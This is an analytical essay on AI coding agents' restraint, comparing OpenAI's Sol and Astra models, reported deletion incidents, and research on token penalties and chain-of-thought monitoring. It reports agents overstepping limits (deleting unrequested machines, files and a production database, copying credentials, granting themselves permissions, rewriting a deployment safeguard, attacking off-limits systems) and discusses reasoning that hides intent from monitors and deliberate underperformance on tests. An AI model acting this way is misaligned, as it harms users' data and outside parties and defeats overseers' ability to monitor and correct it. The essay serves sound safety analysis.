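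Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI described both rates as low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a later simulation, Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, a rate of about 0.135%. OpenAI increased the number of categories it tracked between the two cards, so this rate may not match the earlier one.

One of Sol's severity-3 actions during real use inside OpenAI was destructive. A user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its files in the cloud, Sol searched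 hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user hadn't authorised it to move credentials.

OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that Sol overreached more than GPT-5.5 partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest effort settings, which OpenAI's employees often use. Prompts that emphasised persistence could make the problem worse. These explanations are consistent with the worry that rewarding completed tasks teaches agents to get around obstacles, but OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the cause.

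The simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, though the judge was Sol itself. The monitoring model rated only the final turn, so the method may miss damage that builds up over a long job. OpenAI's employees also use the agent differently from customers, and the company cautions against treating the results as a direct measure of the risk to customers. However, it saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real internal use, so the simulation alone probably didn't cause the difference.

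The results of the overwrite test and the simulation can both be correct. Sol may have learned to keep a user's edits without learning to avoid destructive actions in general, and many situations in the simulation involve no conflicting edit.

### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June, when it published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). In the full card, published on 9 July, OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's work as a coding agent, especially on long jobs. That month, users reported that Sol had deleted their files.

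Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained how Sol could delete a user's home directory, the folder that holds most of their files. A computer stores this folder's location in a variable called HOME. Sol tried to point HOME to a temporary folder, but then deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and said it happened when users had given the agent full access to their computers.

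Codex normally runs in a sandbox, which would have protected the rest of the home directory. A user who grants full access removes that protection and has to rely on the model to act carefully. The accident resembled the one in which an agent running on Claude wiped a programmer's home directory.

Rewarding the agent for keeping a simulated user's edits would do little to prevent it from mistakenly deleting the home directory. During training, the agent usually works in a disposable copy of a computer, where the home directory may contain nothing of value. If the agent deletes it after finishing the task, the run can still get a full score. To discourage this, OpenAI would have to put files there that the agent should preserve and lower the score if the agent deletes them.

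The software vendor Hyrax (2026) relayed a different kind of accident on its blog. Bruno Lemos, a developer at Unlayer, reported that Sol had cleared his entire production database. He posted a screenshot of a message from the model acknowledging that it had run destructive tests by mistake. A vendor's retelling of a social media post is weak evidence of what happened, and the model's message adds little. Hyrax also criticised OpenAI for releasing Sol after documenting its tendency to overreach. The dates support that criticism, though a developer that published no such measurements would have been harder to criticise.

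OpenAI hasn't indicated in the GPT-5.6 card that it retrained Sol because of the deletions. In August it added results on malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, but left the section on destructive actions unchanged. OpenAI could have retrained the model without updating that section. There is more evidence that training changed for the next generation.

### Astra's training and tests

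GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, did much better than Sol on most of the company's tests of restraint. OpenAI says it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they occur in training. This is the clearest public statement that one of its released models was trained with something like an authorisation penalty. OpenAI also trained Astra to take care over actions with serious consequences, and made changes throughout training, from the data the model first learned from to the grading of its practice runs. OpenAI hasn't published the weight of the penalty or compared Astra with a version trained without it.

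The card includes a new measure of destructive actions. OpenAI gave agents tasks in realistic email, browsing and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. Every task could be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to get the user's approval and is on by default for users.

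| Share of runs with each outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy prevented more than half of Sol's misaligned outcomes, including all the destructive actions. It made little difference to Astra, which mostly behaved well without it. OpenAI therefore seems to have replaced a written instruction with a trained habit for these tasks, as it tried to do for overwrites in GPT-5.6. Sol's results also show that written instructions can prevent a lot of damage when a model's training is incomplete, so removing the cautious prompts from GPT-5.6 was risky.

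OpenAI repeated its simulation of employees' coding work with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received in the same 54,218 tasks. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the new family, received 42 flags in 50,319 tasks, 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. This reduction is less certain because the numbers are closer.

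Such a reduction could justify a noticeable loss of completed work. Astra had about 0.72 fewer serious flags than Sol per 1,000 tasks. If the average flagged action would have cost someone $100, Astra avoided $0.072 of harm per task. A developer that bore half of this harm would save 3.6 cents per task, enough to cover the loss of 1.8% of tasks worth $2 each. The $100 and the borne share are invented, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't include how much work Astra left unfinished because of its restraint.

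Astra still overreached in ways that a busy programmer might welcome. In one simulated case, a user asked it to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. It also looked for credentials more often than Sol, though it had fewer flags overall.

OpenAI also tested how the models responded to explicit restrictions, such as a message denying them access. At maximum effort, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. In a harder test, OpenAI gave the models cybersecurity problems that they could rarely solve and planted the answer in an off-limits system. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI developed this test after the Hugging Face attack but says it didn't train Astra specifically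 for the test.

Some of the good results may reflect Astra's ability to recognise a test. In the simulated coding work, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the sessions where either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This reduces the concern, but Astra may sometimes have recognised a test without writing that down.

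The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions in these tests included creating false identities and trying to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it went beyond the scope in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

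Sol did better on this kind of test. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much better at hacking, so some of the difference may be in ability rather than willingness. But a more capable agent has to be considerably more restrained just to keep the danger to outside victims the same.

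### Longer jobs and closer supervision

At the end of September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously and take on recurring work. When OpenAI tested how they handled changes in circumstances partway through a task, they responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the tester explicitly changed their permissions. This is encouraging for interruption restraint, because adjusting when a user withdraws permission involves much of the same behavior as stopping when told to.

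The models did worse when they had to work out the limits for themselves. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the authorised scope often changed without anyone saying so. With five tasks between the first and last, 8.6% of samples contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into another, and with ten, 19.7% did. None was severe, but the results suggest that restraint measured on short tasks may overstate how restrained an agent will be over weeks of work.

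OpenAI also monitors Astra while customers use it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a system that reads the agent's reasoning and checks its actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, including by making destructive changes. The system can pause or end the activity. OpenAI says the monitoring requires significant computing power, so the company has accepted a higher inference cost in return for more restraint. A sceptic who expects only cheaper behaviour to last would not have predicted this, but the company can scale the monitoring back without training a new model.

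### Comparisons with other companies' agents

It is hard to tell from system cards whether OpenAI's agents overreach more than its competitors' agents. OpenAI warns that its severity ratings aren't directly comparable even between its own cards, and another company's ratings would differ further. Experiments that give several companies' models the same tasks are more useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used office tasks, and Choudhury and colleagues used a shared code repository. Both groups found large differences between models, even though all the companies sell to similar customers. Neither experiment measured how often an agent destroys its user's data.

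The measured rate also depends on the test. In a May 2026 study, researchers simulated errors in 1,920 agent runs and found misbehaviour of medium or high severity in 64.79% of them. That is roughly 480 times the rate of serious flags for Sol in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work. The study also counted less serious misbehaviour, but much of the gap probably comes from presenting the agent with an error. OpenAI's test of access restrictions also presented an obstacle in every run, and Sol tried to get around it in 64% of them. An agent can therefore appear very safe in ordinary use and still behave badly in most of the situations where restraint matters.

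### A repaired restraint or a loosened one

Those who think customers pay for restraint can find support in these results. OpenAI trained its agents to keep users' edits in November 2025, described the same method in February and was still training for this in July. It kept testing for the problem and published the scores, in which its new flagship did slightly worse than the old one. Its next generation of models did much better on broader tests. The people who lost files were customers who could complain directly to the company that had trained the model, whereas PocketOS had bought its agent through another company.

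A sceptic can point to OpenAI's decision to remove the cautious prompts. OpenAI said it wanted more autonomy, and it released the resulting model knowing that it scored lower on avoiding overwrites and overreached more often in simulated work. The improvement came after the deletions and the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company, and it may not last once the attention fades. OpenAI has already had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

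The timing doesn't entirely support the sceptic's account of the repair. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment partly by changing the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. It released Astra less than two months after the deletions, so it had probably made some of these changes before the bad publicity. The company may already have been trying to correct the overreach it had measured in Sol.

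The evidence favours the view that customers will keep this restraint in place. OpenAI loosened a prompt, but there is no sign that it dropped the training. However, it could have reduced the weight of the reward without telling anyone, which might produce the small decline that Sol showed. Running the same overwrite test on future models with the same prompts would help distinguish a lasting decline from chance.

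The results provide less information about restraints that protect outsiders. A programmer whose edits disappear will probably notice the same day and blame the agent, but the maintainers of an open-source project may never find out which company's agent sent them malicious code. If OpenAI's models continue to improve at protecting users' files but not at staying out of other people's systems, that would be strong evidence that restraint depends on who can penalize the developer.

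## Is a frugal agent a restrained one?

Suppose the sceptic is right and developers eventually keep only the token penalty. The public would still have some protection if agents that use little computation also tend to take and damage little.

### Using little and taking much

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, because energy, time and materials help with almost any goal. An agent has more to put toward its goal whether it gets more of these or wastes less of what it has. By his argument, the same agent would therefore tend to be both frugal and acquisitive, much as a company may cut its costs and spend the savings on buying its competitors.

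Thorstad's objection applies here too, since an agent doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would help it. But even if he is right, an agent's low computing bill is no reason to expect it to leave other people's resources alone.

A developer can limit what an agent spends, what it acquires or what effects it has, and an agent can respect one of these limits while breaking another. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise 2,000 customer complaints, which take 5 million tokens to read. The agent finds another team's login key in a shared folder and writes a short script that uses that team's account to send the complaints to a second model. The table compares this with two other ways of doing the job, using invented figures.

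| What the agent does | Tokens it uses | Tokens billed to another team | What it acquires | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every complaint | 5,000,000 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deletes the oldest 1,600 and reads the rest | 1,000,000 | 0 | Nothing | 1,600 complaints |
| Uses the other team's account | 20,000 | 5,000,000 | A login key | Nothing |

If all three summaries pass, a token penalty that counts only the agent's own tokens ranks the run that borrowed an account first and the honest run last. An impact penalty would catch the deletion but might miss the borrowed account, because its only trace is a charge on someone's bill. Permission restraint would rule out the borrowed account, but not the deletion if the agent had authority to delete complaints.

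Agents have made similar acquisitions in tests. OpenAI's Astra system card describes a simulated coding job in which a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. In another job, where Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI doesn't suggest that Astra did either to save tokens, but neither action needs much computation, so a token penalty would do little to discourage them.

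### What a tight budget prevents

The case for budgets as a safety measure is that an agent with fewer steps has fewer chances to do harm. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying something, the chance of an accident is about 18% for a job of 200 actions and 5% for a job of 50.

Budgets could also prevent harm that takes a long time to carry out. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra's attacks on outside software included first making useful contributions to win the developers' trust. An agent with few tokens to spare couldn't easily do that. OpenAI suspects that Sol's overreach was partly due to persistence, so a tight budget might also have made it rarer.

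However, some of the worst accidents need very few steps. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data in nine seconds.

A trained habit of frugality is also weaker than a fixed limit, because the agent can still keep going when a job is difficult. Developers often want this, and Moonshot's Toggle deliberately allows it. But agents seem most likely to look for a forbidden route when the permitted one isn't working, as in the office tasks where the official route was blocked. The token penalty may therefore be weakest when a fixed limit would be most useful for safety.

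A fixed token limit does stop an agent, though perhaps at a bad moment. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) limited agents to 5 million tokens, and many ran out before finishing. Some did substantially better when the researchers let them continue, which suggests that they had kept poor track of their token use. The experiment measured the quality of the work, not damage, but an agent that runs out of tokens while moving a database could leave half the data in each place. Limiting each agent also doesn't limit what many agents do together. A large group, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do a great deal of damage even if each agent had a modest limit.

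### Checking or guessing

As in the laptop example, the token penalty can also make an agent less careful. Suppose an agent has to speed up an online shop's database. In one run, it uses 12,000 tokens to read the documentation, ask the user whether any other program needs an old table, and delete only what nobody uses. In another run, it uses 8,000 tokens because it guesses that nobody needs the table and deletes it. The shop works in both cases, so the grader marks both as correct.

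The two runs have a mean length of 10,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000. With a penalty strength $\alpha$ of 0.2, Arora and Zanette's reward gives the careful run 0.854 and the guess 0.946.

Guessing has to fail fairly often before training stops favouring it. If the careful run always passes and a guess fails with probability $p$, the average scores are equal when

$$0.946\,(1-p)=0.854, \qquad p\approx 0.098$$

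With the mean and standard deviation held fixed, training therefore favours guessing if guesses fail the graded task less than about 10% of the time. In practice, both statistics change as the model learns. If nine in ten correct runs are guesses, the careful run is further from the average and the threshold rises to about 12%.

Only failures the grader detects count towards this threshold. Suppose that in 5% of guesses the deleted table feeds another team's monthly accounts. The shop's tests don't cover those accounts, so the guess still scores 0.946 points. Training would favour guessing even if the damage to the accounts far outweighed the 4,000 tokens saved by guessing.

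An impact penalty could make checking score higher than guessing, but it would have to offset the token penalty. Guessing scores 0.092 points more and does damage in one run out of 20, so the developer would have to deduct about 1.85 points for each damaged set of accounts, assuming it detects them all. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, about 0.46 points would be enough. A developer that drops only the impact penalty is therefore discouraging checks, and it would discourage them less if it dropped the token penalty too.

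This problem comes from what the developer counts, so the developer could exempt the tokens an agent spends on reading documentation or asking questions. The agent might then ask needless questions, since they would not be penalized. The developer could also choose a lower $\alpha$, but would lose some of the savings. Nohara and colleagues found that the best strength differed between models and methods, so a developer has to search for it anyway. The developer will probably judge the candidates by tokens and accuracy, and neither measure would show the damaged accounts.

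Checking doesn't always use more tokens overall. If a wrong guess leads to an hour of debugging, an agent may learn that reading the documentation first uses fewer tokens. This may partly explain why the efficiency penalty in *Synthesize and Reward* improved its agent's work. The penalty is most likely to discourage checks that protect something outside the task.

### What models leave out when they write less

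The most relevant experiments mostly involve models that answer questions, and their results are mixed. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small model learned to trade accuracy for shorter answers, as in the check-or-guess example. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for each token. After 50 training steps, its average answer to primary-school maths problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average score on those problems still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21. The penalty was unusually harsh, and the better-designed ones described earlier did far less damage.

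Some researchers remove verification on purpose. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that roughly 35 to 45% of four large models' reasoning on maths problems came after they had reached the right answer, and much of it was double-checking. They trained two smaller models to stop as soon as the correct answer appeared, with a penalty for stopping earlier. Output fell by about half and accuracy by about 2%.

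Cheng and colleagues could identify redundant checks because they had the correct answers. A deployed model doesn't have them, and it may have learned simply to stop at the first plausible answer. The small loss of accuracy suggests that this rarely matters in maths. But by the same standard, an agent's check for backups would look redundant whenever the task succeeded without it.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested whether models with shortened reasoning still refused harmful requests and recognised questions they couldn't answer. One method, L1, rewards a model for matching a length stated in its instructions. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

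| Version of the model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Completion of harmful agent tasks | Recognised unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| Told to be concise, no training | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Trained for safety as well as brevity | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% |

L1 made the model noticeably less safe on the 400 harmful requests. The rise on the harmful agent tasks is less certain because there were only 176 tasks. The other two versions did no worse than the original on these tasks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the shortening method matters more than brevity itself. Their own method, the last in the table, shortened reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks and made another 8-billion-parameter model refuse more harmful requests.

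The results on unanswerable questions may be more relevant to an agent that has to decide whether to ask, because an agent that doesn't notice missing information won't ask for it. L1 made Qwen3-8B slightly better at recognising unanswerable questions, but it reduced the share that a 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%. Larger models may be less impaired by the pressure to be brief, though two models are too few to establish that.

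None of these tests measures permission restraint directly. A model that refuses to help with fraud is resisting its user, which is different from asking the user's permission before deleting a table. A more direct experiment would train the same agent with and without a token penalty, on tasks where skipping a check sometimes causes damage the grader can't see, and count the skipped checks and the cases of damage.

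### Monitoring shorter reasoning

A token penalty could also make unrestrained behaviour harder to detect. Monitoring models, such as the one used for Astra, rely partly on the agent's written reasoning. In tests reported in its system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer. An agent that writes "the user didn't authorise this, but it will work" shows the monitor that it is overstepping, and a token penalty gives it a reason to leave that sentence out.

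Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether this happens. They trained three models to reason more briefly, using a fixed token limit, L1 and the length reward from Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. They then gave the models information that might sway their answers, such as a user's political views, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning when it had swayed them.

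The monitor mostly still worked on the shortened reasoning. In the tests with users' views, its score (from 0 to 1, counting both missed cases and false alarms) never fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading hint, it scored nearly as well on most of the shortened models as on the originals, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered its score by more than 0.2 for all three models. In one case, the prompt stated that doctors most often chose a particular wrong answer. The original model's reasoning acknowledged following the doctors, while the shortened model gave the same answer with a purely clinical argument.

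The same researchers also measured how well a model's reasoning on one case helped other models predict its answer on a similar case. Predictability fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method, mainly because the models became less consistent. One model originally based its diabetes diagnoses almost entirely on glucose levels. After L1 training, its reasoning still gave glucose as the main factor, but it diagnosed diabetes about a quarter of the time in patients with normal glucose. If an agent's restraint became similarly inconsistent, a supervisor who read that it always checks for backups could no longer rely on it. But Moonshot's reward made one model more predictable while shortening its reasoning by 65%, so this loss is avoidable too.

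Earlier studies also disagreed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, although some models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2026 that length penalties did make monitoring harder, but in toy tasks. None of this work settles the question for agents that use tools on long jobs. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee effective monitoring either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitors can miss what influenced a model even on tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

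### Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI's own models are a more worrying example, though it isn't clear that a token penalty is responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as easy to monitor as GPT-5.5 on average, but harder on some questions of moral judgement, where its reasoning was shorter. Most of that gap disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. Sol's destructive actions became easier to detect because it described planned deletions more explicitly. The card's discussion of monitoring doesn't attribute any loss to a length penalty.

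Astra was substantially harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model, says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but doesn't mention length or a length penalty. The full card says that most of the decline in monitorability came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. It doesn't say that a length penalty made the reasoning shorter. Astra's greater ability could also have shortened it, because Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Length doesn't explain the whole decline, since Astra's reasoning in the test of destructive actions revealed less than Sol's even when it was equally long.

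Astra's reasoning sometimes became disproportionately short when OpenAI merely told it that a monitor was reading. This is a problem for a developer that rewards brevity, because a token penalty rewards short reasoning whether the model is being efficient or is writing less because it thinks it is being watched.

The decline also makes Astra's better behaviour less certain. If the monitor in OpenAI's simulated coding work missed a larger share of Astra's serious violations than of Sol's, the real improvement was smaller than the reported 53%. The improvement would disappear entirely only if the monitor caught Astra's violations less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for obvious damage such as deleted cloud data, partly because monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Astra therefore probably became more restrained while writing less, which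 is evidence against the idea that brevity always makes an agent careless.

Monitoring actions is less useful when an agent does something subtle, such as deliberately performing badly on a safety test, which looks like an honest mistake from the actions alone. OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit in the card. A developer would also find it hard to put a price on the loss. Shorter reasoning saves money on every task and on the monitor's reading, while the violations a monitor misses don't appear in the developer's accounts.

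Future models may not need to write down their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that can do more calculation between written tokens. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over what it writes. Several safety experts were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable. Without one, a company that pays for longer reasoning to supervise its agents has to compete with companies that don't.
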